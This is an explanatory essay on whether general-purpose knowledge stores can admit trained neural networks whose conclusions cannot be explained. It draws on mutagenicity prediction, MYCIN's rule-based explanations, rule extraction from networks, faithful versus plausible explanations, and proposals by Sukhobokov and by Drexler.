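# Trained Networks in General-Purpose Knowledge Stores: Using Conclusions That Cannot Be Explained

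## The question and the terms it depends on

A knowledge store is a shared collection of facts, rules, documents and models that many people and programs query for many purposes. Builders of such stores have traditionally wanted to trace every answer to its reasons, whether a measurement, a document, or a written rule of the kind that MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, could display on request. A trained neural network often gives good answers, but nobody can follow the steps that led to them. Some designers would include such networks anyway, as in the "canned knowledge" proposal, arguing that people already use the conclusions of human experts who cannot fully explain how they reached them.

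### One query, three kinds of answer

A drug manufacturer finds traces of an unintended chemical in a new tablet and asks a knowledge store whether the impurity causes mutations. The question is routine because chemicals that damage DNA can cause cancer. Under ICH M7(R2), the international guideline on such impurities, the manufacturer first searches databases and the literature for test results. If there are none, it runs two computer predictions, one based on rules written by experts and the other on a statistical model.

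If the store holds a test result, it will usually come from the Ames test, which *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* (2025) describes. A laboratory applies the chemical to bacteria that cannot make the nutrient histidine. If the chemical is a mutagen, some of the bacteria regain that ability. The user can then ask which strains the laboratory used and whether it added rat-liver extract to stand in for mammalian metabolism, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

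If nobody has tested the chemical, rules may still give an answer. The molecule contains an aromatic amino group, and such groups easily turn into nitrogen ions that react with DNA, according to *Chemical rules for optimization of chemical mutagenicity via matched molecular pairs analysis* (2023). Chemicals that react with DNA tend to cause mutations, so this one probably does. The user can ask for the reason behind each step and dispute it. For example, if the drug itself carries the same group in the same position and has tested negative, the guideline lets the manufacturer treat the impurity as non-mutagenic.

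Given a molecule, a trained network might return "mutagenic, 0.87". The user can sensibly ask how often the network has been right about similar molecules and what data its developers trained it on. But there is no comparable answer to why the network returned that result, since the literal answer is a very long list of multiplications.

### Why seeing the weights is not enough

The rule-based answer needs a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules as explicit statements, and an inference engine, a program that combines those statements to derive new ones. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates both with Cyc, a store of common sense that a team has built by hand over four decades. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to determine whether the person is smiling. The knowledge base supplies the rules that a daughter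 is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. The engine assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. It then rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps explains why.

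Such a chain is an argument, not a proof, because each rule holds only by default. If ten independent steps each hold 95 percent of the time, all ten hold only about 60 percent of the time. Making reasoning visible also takes a lot of labor, as with Cyc, which took some 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus, who want every answer traceable to its sources, grant that people seldom hold each other to that standard.

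A neural network consists of layers of simple units, not statements that can be combined. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that this procedure is well understood; students program it in a first course. The difficulty lies in understanding the trained network, whose weights no one chose.

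Developers can print all of a network's weights, so secrecy is not the obstacle to explaining its conclusions. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish having access to every step of a process from being able to survey the steps, which means checking them within the time and attention a human has. Checking every multiplication in a network would take more time than anyone has, even though a person can redo any one of them with a pencil.

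Someone with unlimited patience who checked every weight in a network would confirm only the arithmetic. A reader can object to "People love their children" because it is a claim about the world, but a single weight is usually not a claim about anything. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that many deep networks represent abstract properties of their training material in ways that do not map neatly onto individual weights. Finding those representations does not guarantee understanding either, because some of them may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field, a point that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up from the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

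### Opaque to whom, and for what

Humphreys also supplied the standard definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps one would cite to explain or justify the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. On this definition, a process is opaque relative to a particular person, and Zednik adds that which elements are relevant depends on that person's task.

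Zednik's example is a program that scores loan applications. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and in which format. The back-office employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts counted. An examiner wants to know whether a foreign birthplace raised the score, and an engineer wants to know which internal variables to change if it did. The same program can be clear enough for the teller but opaque to the examiner. A general-purpose store has users of all these kinds, so the claim that its network is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies who needs to know what.

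Julian Newman does not accept that opacity is permanent. He considers it a symptom of poor engineering, because well-designed software comes in modules that people can check one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering deliberately hides details from users. Their reply is stronger for trained networks, because no engineer designed the inner modules.

### Four things that run together

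People who ask for an explanation may want an account of a particular output, an account of the model as a whole, a reason to believe the claim, or the source's track record. They can have any one of these without the other three.

*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) recounts a case presented by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The snow explains why the classifier labeled one photograph "wolf", but it is a poor reason to believe that the animal is a wolf. It also doesn't fully explain the model or show how often the model is wrong.

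An explanation of how a model works in general can leave a single output unexplained. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses "local interpretation" for asking which parts of one input affected the prediction, and "global interpretation" for asking which features matter in general. A chemist might establish that a network for predicting mutagenicity relies on two particular structures across all molecules. For an impurity that contains both, the chemist still would not know which structure decided the prediction, whether the prediction is true, or how often such predictions are true.

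Reasons to believe a claim can come from outside the network. If the manufacturer runs an Ames test on the impurity and the result is negative, the guideline allows that result to overrule the network's prediction that the impurity is mutagenic. The manufacturer then has good grounds for calling the impurity non-mutagenic, but has learned nothing about how the network works or why it made that prediction.

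*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) uses a search for asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images as an example of a track record on its own. Some 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work then searched the archive and flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 percent. We can use that rate to judge how far to trust the next flag from the same archive, even though nobody knows what the network looks for, but it provides no reason specific to any one streak.

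On some accounts, a known success rate is itself a justification. Durán and Formanek argue that a belief based on a computer simulation is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can survey the process. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise ties the justification of belief to the reliability of a model's outputs, while *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reserves the word "justification" for reasons that someone gives after the decision. For a knowledge store, the important difference is between a reason about the source ("this classifier is right two times in three") and a reason about the subject ("the bacteria did not mutate"). A user who has only the success rate will find it hard to notice when a case is an exception.

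In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a network's track record and an explanation of the network, however good, never add up to knowledge of how the world works. Let *f* be the real relation between a molecule's structure and mutation, *h* the network that approximates *f*, and *g* an explanation of *h*. Testing reliability means comparing the outputs of *h* with the outcomes of *f*, and testing the explanation means comparing *g* with *h*. Neither comparison involves the mechanism inside *f*, so even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate network would describe only the network, whose predictions might depend on something that merely accompanies the cause.

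Oh and Jin accept that accuracy can be reason enough to believe a prediction, and that the explanation may suggest hypotheses worth testing. The argument seems right. In practice, "This impurity is probably mutagenic" can go into the store based on the network's record, but "It is mutagenic because of its amino group" is a separate entry that needs chemical evidence.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

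All this assumes that the explanation describes the network correctly, and many explanations do not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a loan explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it, which is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this combination is the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge may mistake the explanation of a reoffending score for the model's actual reasoning.

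Asking users whether an explanation helped does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because they would already have to understand the model, in which case they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks and kinds of input. How to measure the degree is still unsolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

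Even a faithful explanation would not protect users from error, because the answer it explains can be wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites evidence that specific explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

### What a store needs from any entry

A store whose users cannot all be experts needs five things from every entry, whether it is a fact, a rule or a network.

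1. A stated scope. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) requires developers of mutagenicity models to define the range of chemicals a model covers and to warn users when a molecule falls outside it. The need is real. In an international challenge that Umansky, Woods and colleagues (2026), in *AmesNet*, describe, the competing models detected on average only 46 percent of the mutagens among molecules unlike their training data.

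2. A confidence that means something. Of all the answers a source marks "90 percent", about nine in ten should turn out right. A rule that holds only by default needs such a mark as much as a network does.

3. Provenance. For a test result this is the laboratory and the method; for a rule, its author and evidence. For a network it includes the training data, the version and the validation results, much of which European regulators can request on a standard form.

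4. A way to detect conflict with other entries. Cyc has a tool that alerts its editors when a new statement seems to contradict an old one. A network's beliefs are not written down anywhere, so a store can compare only its outputs with other entries. The drug guideline does roughly this by pairing a statistical model with a rule-based one and allowing experts to review disagreements.

5. A way to correct it. An editor can delete a false rule and withdraw the answers that depended on it. With a network, the store can override a single output, as the Ames test does, but the fault that produced it stays in the weights and may affect the next molecule.

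The list does not include an explanation, because requiring one would settle the dispute by definition. Even the drug regulators' last criterion is only whether there is enough information to *assess* a possible mechanism. A network might meet all five demands and remain opaque. The demands about conflict and correction look the hardest for an opaque network to meet, because the source of an error is easier to find when you can see how the answer was produced.

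### Admitting the output, recovering the reasons

May a knowledge store admit an output that nobody can explain? Doboszewski and Elder say yes for astronomy, under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of realistic possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases that their choices introduce. They must also test the method on cases where other methods have given trustworthy answers. In other cases, its results should agree with independent evidence.

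The conditions are sensible, but they are better suited to a research team that knows its field than to a general-purpose store, whose users bring questions nobody anticipated. Doboszewski and Elder themselves describe a model that estimated the density of matter in simulated universes from a single galaxy, to within about 10 percent. It failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations, and its developers could not easily find out why because the network is opaque.

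Whether anyone can recover the missing reasons is a separate question, and a store might admit a network today in the hope that they will be easier to recover later. For the mutation query, *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* (2024) compares the structures that a network had learned to respond to with those that chemists already knew to be toxic. The researchers chose mutagenicity because its mechanism is well understood, so they could tell a good explanation from a bad one. A recovered reason would be far more useful where chemists do not yet know the mechanism, but they would also have much less to check it against.

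## MYCIN's visible rules and the first attempts to extract rules from networks

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Its medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules that experts had supplied and anyone could read. This makes it a good case for examining how much a readable knowledge store explains, before asking whether a trained network can be turned into one.

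### Chaining backwards from a goal

Rule 009 is typical. If a bacterium is round and Gram-negative (it does not hold a particular dye), the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", weighted 0.8 out of 1, that it is *Neisseria*.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how the program combined such rules. It started from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and looked up every rule with a conclusion about that goal. Each condition in those rules then became a goal of its own. If no rule could settle a condition, the program put the question to the doctor. In one consultation, the chain ran as follows:

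1. The goal was the identity of an organism in a blood culture. Rule 003 could help, but it needed the organism's category.
2. Rule 037 could supply the category. Three of its conditions already held: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. The fourth was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital.
3. No rule had anything to conclude about that, so it became question 15 to the doctor.

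Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN displayed Rule 037, with the three conditions already established listed separately from the one still open, and showed that the answer would help determine the category. A second WHY brought up Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The command HOW traced a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question.

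During a consultation, MYCIN stored a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried, noting where a rule had failed. The WHY command moved up the tree and the HOW command moved down it, while templates turned the rules into English. Because the explanations came from a record of the actual steps, they were almost guaranteed to be faithful.

MYCIN's explanations did not cover everything. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, points out that they left out the ordinary program code that produced the lists of recommended drugs. Long chains of rules were also hard to follow, though MYCIN's were fairly short.

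### A blinded test of the advice

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same case summaries MYCIN used. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists at other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

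The evaluators found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 percent of 80 ratings. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent, and the best of them reached 62.5. The actual treatments scored 57.5 percent, the resident 45 and the student 30. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, while the student's failed to do so three times.

The study suggests that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists on hard cases, although there were only ten. The gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, too small to show that MYCIN was better. The score measures agreement with experts, not how often the advice was right, and the experts disagreed a lot. For one patient, MYCIN recommended penicillin, which four evaluators had also chosen. The other four rated it unacceptable because they wanted to add a second drug.

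### What the rules left out

The evaluators never saw MYCIN's explanations, which were tested separately in GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that he was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student.

One of MYCIN's rules was that a patient under eight should not get the antibiotic tetracycline, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. MYCIN's rules contained neither the chemistry nor the fact that people dislike having black teeth, so the program could display the rule but not the reason for it.

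The omission made no difference in ordinary cases. But suppose the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would stop it. A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can see that stained teeth are the lesser harm and prescribe the drug anyway. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell that this case is an exception, and neither can someone who knows only a network's success rate.

Clancey found that the rules also hid the strategy for reaching a diagnosis. One rule links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, but first requires the patient to be over 17. The age condition is there only to keep the program from asking about a child's drinking, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the medical ones. MYCIN checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial because a rule's author had listed the conditions in that order. It tried the rules in numerical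 order, so it often considered one possibility before another because someone had typed in that rule earlier.

According to Clancey, the weights in MYCIN's rules about causes generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider. A rule marked 0.8 could therefore be good medical advice even if it was not right eight times in ten.

Clancey and colleagues rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated the strategy separately. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

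### A trace is not a justification

William Swartout ran into the same problem with a program at MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. In trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked both how the program calculated a dose and why it reduced one. The program could translate its own code into English. For high blood calcium, the translation was that if the level was above 10, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75. The reason for the reduction was missing from the translation. Calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over as pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm.

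In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout distinguishes a trace, which shows what a program did, from a justification, which shows why doing that was reasonable. A programmer needs the medical reasons while writing the program, but the program can run without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The philosopher Alex John London later drew on Swartout in a debate discussed below with the pneumonia risk model.

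Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, used another program to write the advisor. This program started from medical facts, such as the effects of calcium on the heart, and general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something makes its side effects worse. It recorded how each step of the advisor followed from these, so a doctor could ask for the reason behind a step. The medical facts still needed evidence, because a false statement about calcium would have produced a justification for the wrong dose.

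Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, similarly calls the reasons supplied for rules after-the-fact design rationales. They help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule, and improve it, but they do not prove that the rule is correct.

A store can thus be fully readable and still fail to justify its answers, which weakens the case for keeping networks out simply because nobody can read them. But a network's answers are still harder to justify than MYCIN's. MYCIN's missing reasons were mostly available in medical knowledge outside the program, and researchers could recover many of them by asking the people who wrote its rules, which they cannot do with a trained network.

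### "Some other category"

Builders of expert systems, programs that give advice from an expert's knowledge, often treated explanation as part of the definition. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, wrote that a program that decides well but cannot explain itself in terms an expert can relate to may have great value, but "belongs to some other category", such as automatic control. This definition leaves open whether a knowledge store should contain both kinds of program.

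Michie thought that a program could learn readable rules from examples, so experts did not have to write them. Tests in his laboratory had shown that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words. Michie describes a project on soybean diseases in which the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen worked out rules with the researchers. These rules gave the correct diagnosis in 83 percent of 376 new cases, and in 93 percent after Jacobsen improved them. Rules that a program had learned from 307 diagnosed cases were correct in all but one of the same 376. Jacobsen adopted the learned rules as reference material.

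So a system can learn from data without being opaque. But neural networks were often more accurate than methods that learned rules directly, and researchers wanted both the accuracy and the rules.

### From weights to rules

In a 1988 ACM article, Stephen Gallant proposed building a network from training examples and using it as the knowledge base of an expert system. In such a *connectionist expert system*, the weights and connections take the place of explicit rules (Alpaslan and Tolun, 1994).

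A very small network shows how such a system's conclusions can still be explained. Suppose a unit has three inputs, B, C and D, each either 0 or 1. Each has a weight of 2, and the unit fires if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 3. With one input on, the sum is 2, and with two it is 4, so the unit fires exactly when at least two inputs are on.

If B and C are on, the sum is already 4, and D cannot change the result. Gallant's program used this kind of reasoning to reach conclusions before it had all the data. It could then print the inputs that had determined the conclusion as an if-then rule. Such a rule is exact for that unit and that case, so no one had to measure how well it matched, but it does not describe the whole network.

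One can describe the unit completely by listing every combination of inputs that makes it fire: B and C, B and D, or C and D. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) replace such lists with a single "M-of-N" rule, here "at least 2 of {B, C, D}". The two forms are logically equivalent, but the M-of-N rule is much shorter when many inputs are interchangeable.

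Real weights are rarely equal, so the method first sorts the weights coming into each unit into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then removes groups that don't affect whether the unit fires, and retrains the thresholds to correct some of the errors these changes cause. Finally, it writes out the rules. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has three inputs with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. The four weak inputs add up to only 4.4, which can't make up for a missing strong input, so the unit's rule reduces to "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

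Towell and Shavlik tried this on two DNA tasks. One was to recognize promoters, the short sequences that start the expression of a gene. They turned biologists' textbook rules into a network and trained it on 106 examples. The inner units therefore had names, such as the region 35 positions before a gene, and the method assumes that training does not change what those units mean. Rules extracted from a network that was not built from existing rules would be about unnamed units.

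Towell and Shavlik measured the rules' *fidelity*, the share of examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer. On the training examples, fidelity was 99 percent for promoters and 93 percent for the other task, finding the boundaries at which cells cut unneeded stretches out of a gene. The rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples.

When the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it much less often than the averages suggest, only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for the boundaries. There were few such errors, so the percentages are rough. Still, a user who wants to know why a network made a mistake would usually find that the rules had not made it. In those cases the rules explain the network poorly, even though they classify more accurately than it does.

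### Asking the network instead

M-of-N extraction works from the network's parameters, which *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) calls a "decompositional" approach. "Pedagogical" methods, such as TREPAN, use only the network's behavior. Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It sends inputs to the network and builds a decision tree that imitates the answers. Each branching point can use an M-of-N test. TREPAN can make up new inputs, so it never runs out of data, and it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

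Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 branching points and measured fidelity on examples that neither the network nor the tree had seen. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of C4.5's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
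| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees beat C4.5 on every task, though for promoters the difference could be due to chance. Imitating a good network seems a better way to get a readable tree than learning one from the data. But for promoters, the tree gave a different answer from the network on one example in seven, so it does not explain the network's answers on those examples.

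Fidelity is also weaker than faithfulness, because it compares only answers. Suppose that members of Congress always voted the same way on two bills. A tree that used one bill could match a network that relied on the other, and no test on real voting records would reveal the difference. TREPAN's invented inputs help somewhat, because it draws each vote separately and so includes cases where the votes on the two bills differ. However, it may fit the tree to combinations of votes that never occur. Circuit tracing, a recent method for language models covered in a later section, examines a network's internal steps instead.

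### Why the lists become unreadable

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs. A unit that fires when at least 2 of 3 equal inputs are on needs three ordinary rules. One that fires when at least 10 of 20 are on needs 184,756. An M-of-N rule can state either condition in one line, but only if the inputs are interchangeable. If the 20 weights all differ, whoever extracts the rules has to either list the combinations or group unequal weights and accept some errors. These units feed into others, so the errors can spread.

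Small weights also make rules harder to extract. One small weight hardly affects the outcome, but a hundred together may decide it, and Towell and Shavlik say these cumulative effects are the usual reason extracted rules differ from the network. Even with a cap on the number of rules, the program they used to list combinations for the promoter network produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, which matched the network on only 87 percent of the training examples. A closer match would have taken many more rules, and a list long enough to reproduce the network exactly would be no easier to survey than the weights. Towell and Shavlik called even the much shorter M-of-N rules, which condensed a network of some 3,000 connections, "somewhat murky".

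A designer could add extracted rules to a store without treating them as explanations. The rules could be tested on new cases and admitted in their own right, like Jacobsen's soybean rules, and the network left out. In Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, that would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points. To avoid that loss, a designer might prefer to keep the network and offer the extracted tree as its explanation. But the tree cannot explain the cases that the network gets right and the tree gets wrong, which are the reason to keep the network.

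## The proposal to admit trained networks as human experts are admitted

In *A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI* (2024), Sukhobokov, Belousov and colleagues would admit a trained network to a knowledge store even without a detailed explanation of its answers. They are designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match the whole range of human abilities. The knowledge store is the system's memory, a single knowledge base for everything it knows, in whatever form.

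### One graph for every kind of knowledge

An ordinary graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect them. A store might have one vertex for a drug, another for an impurity, and an edge showing that the drug contains the impurity. Sukhobokov and colleagues start from the metagraph, in which a vertex or an edge can itself contain a graph. They add functions and several dozen types of element for the different forms of knowledge, and call the result an *archigraph*. A laboratory report, a table of test results, a set of rules and a trained network could all be stored in one archigraph, with edges showing that they concern the same chemical.

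Other edges record which element came from which. The paper's example is an edge showing that one text is an abstract of another, and Sukhobokov and colleagues count such records as knowledge in their own right. For the mutation query, edges could lead from the answer "mutagenic, 0.87" to the network that produced it, and from there to the training data. These edges would provide much of the provenance a store needs, but they would not show which training examples mattered for this answer, or how.

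Sukhobokov and colleagues class trained networks as formalized knowledge, along with rules, computer programs and simulation models. They acknowledge that lists of formalized knowledge traditionally leave networks out, partly because it is often impossible to explain their results. They answer in one sentence that, in a broad-purpose knowledge base, the lack of a detailed explanation is no reason to discard a network, just as it is no reason to discard what a person knows. They say networks contain "canned" knowledge, meaning that you enter the initial data and get a result.

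The design does include a learning module that checks new facts and models against the knowledge already in the store. If they conflict, the module can discard the new item or record it and mark the contradiction. To check a network, the module would have to ask it many questions and compare its answers with the store. Discarding whatever strongly contradicts the store would also preserve old mistakes. If the store wrongly lists a chemical as harmless, a network that correctly identifies it as a mutagen will seem to be wrong. It would be safer to mark the contradiction and have a laboratory test the chemical.

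The design is preliminary. The archigraph needs a new kind of database, and Sukhobokov and colleagues describe only 5 of the 17 modules in detail, with a single paragraph for the learning module. There are no results yet, so readers can judge only the argument.

### Drexler's alternative

K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposes a different division of work in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). He describes large general-purpose networks as opaque and error-prone, and would complement or replace them with systems that write what they learn into a shared store. The entries would again be graphs, but their vertices would carry *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meanings, with similar lists for similar meanings. A program could then search billions of entries for the ones closest in meaning to a question.

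Drexler explains the division between networks and an external store in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. Language models had memorized details such as the first 824 digits of pi, and Drexler finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion weights is the best way to store them. Detailed knowledge would go into the external store, while networks would keep the skills and common sense that a system uses all the time. Correcting the store would be a bit like editing a set of statements, and the correction would reach every system that consults the store. Some systems might instead train a network on the store's content to save time, but they would presumably need retraining to pick up the correction.

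Drexler's entries could still be much harder to read than MYCIN's rules. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but they couldn't understand most of its content. However, in a later essay, *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler points out that the entries are separate objects, so each can carry its sources, and editors can add or remove one without retraining anything. Knowledge inside a language model's weights allows neither, so even an unreadable entry would be easier to trace to its sources and to correct.

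The mutagenicity network fits awkwardly into this scheme. It holds general knowledge about chemicals, which belongs in the shared store. But if chemists could write that knowledge out as separate entries, they would hardly need the network. Drexler's design reduces how often a store has to rely on an opaque component, but it probably does not eliminate the need.

### How much of the clarity is in the labels

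Drexler's plan assumes that explicit structure makes knowledge easier to inspect, but the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that much of the apparent clarity comes from labels. One well-known diagram shows that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, that either can make the sidewalk wet, and that a wet sidewalk is slippery. If you replace the words with random strings, a program will compute the same results, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about. It could equally describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. The label "rain" also doesn't guarantee that the variable tracks rain. Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, and that this problem is the same for a diagram as for a network.

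Several people replied that the title goes too far. One pointed out that a model with five unlabeled variables is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, although nobody would understand a model with a trillion variables or one with a quadrillion. Another noted that users of such a diagram at least know what method the program uses to draw conclusions from it. Researchers who discovered that a neural network was using that method would consider it major progress. A third reply was that people can choose what each part means when they build a model by hand, but not when they train a network.

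Hand-built models such as Cyc are easier to inspect because people chose and checked their labels. A program that learned a billion unlabeled vertices from data would be little easier to inspect than a trained network.

### The argument in premises

Sukhobokov and colleagues make their comparison with people in passing. It needs more premises than they give:

1. A store may use a human expert's conclusion even if the expert cannot fully explain how they reached it.
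2. What makes this acceptable is good evidence that the expert is usually right about questions of that kind.
3. There can be equally good evidence that a trained network is usually right about questions of some kind.
4. No other difference between the expert and the network matters to whether the store may use the conclusion.
5. Therefore, the store may use the network's conclusions about questions of that kind, even if nobody can fully explain them.

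The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. London has defended a medical version of the argument, which comes up below with the pneumonia risk model.

### Can people explain themselves?

Some physicians could not justify their own rules to Clancey's team, which supports the first premise. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) generalize the point in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that people demand so much transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A person can usually give reasons for a decision, but those reasons do not reveal the mental process behind it, and people sometimes make them up afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that holding machines to a higher standard is hard to justify.

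This supports Sukhobokov and colleagues less than it might seem. Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to give the kind of reasons that people give, such as that an insurance program rated a driver high risk because of age, inexperience and frequent trips at night. A network that returns only "0.87" does not meet that standard.

The first premise also omits a difference between what experts and networks add to the store. An expert usually contributes particular statements, and an editor can read each one before admitting it. A network keeps producing new statements after it is admitted, and nobody has read them. Admitting a network is more like letting an expert publish in the store without review, which editors would allow for few people and only within the expert's own field.

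### Evidence of being right

The second premise is a form of *reliabilism*, the view that a reliable process justifies belief in its results. Durán and Formanek argue for a version that applies to computer simulations, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They compare opacity with a problem in mathematics. Nobody can verify a statement about all whole numbers by trying each one, so mathematicians use general methods such as induction, and they have to justify the method. Likewise, people who cannot check every step of a computation need grounds for trusting the process as a whole.

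Durán and Formanek name four sources of such grounds:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program does its calculations correctly and whether the results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations;
- expert knowledge.

Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), the evidence Durán would accept there includes sound design and maintenance, a basis in scientific theory or expert assessment, and acceptance by the communities that use the results.

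Some of this evidence is weaker for a trained network than for a simulation. Engineers who simulate a bridge start from the laws of mechanics, which other people have tested for centuries, while the developers of a mutagenicity network start from examples. Acceptance by a community is also poor evidence if most members accept the network because the others do. Most of the evidence for a trained network therefore has to come from tests on new cases.

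Tests are also difficult to rely on because whether a network is "usually right" depends on the questions. Suppose a network is right about 95 percent of familiar molecules and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. If nine in ten test molecules are familiar, it scores 90.5 percent. If nine in ten of the molecules that users ask about are unfamiliar, it is right only 54.5 percent of the time. A human expert's record has the same weakness, but an expert is more likely to notice that the questions have changed.

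The test data can also be wrong. Doboszewski and Elder discuss simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the center of our galaxy. Researchers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder consider this a bigger problem than the opacity of the machine-learning methods that depend on the simulations. A perfect score on simulated cases would show only that the network had learned to reproduce the simulation.

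None of this refutes the third premise, that the evidence for a network can be as good as the evidence for an expert. It can even be better in one respect, because evaluators can run a network on thousands of cases with known answers, whereas the specialists in the MYCIN study prescribed for ten. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some medical imaging systems come close to deserving deference, because they have a narrow task and have gone through rigorous clinical validation, but expects few current systems to qualify easily.

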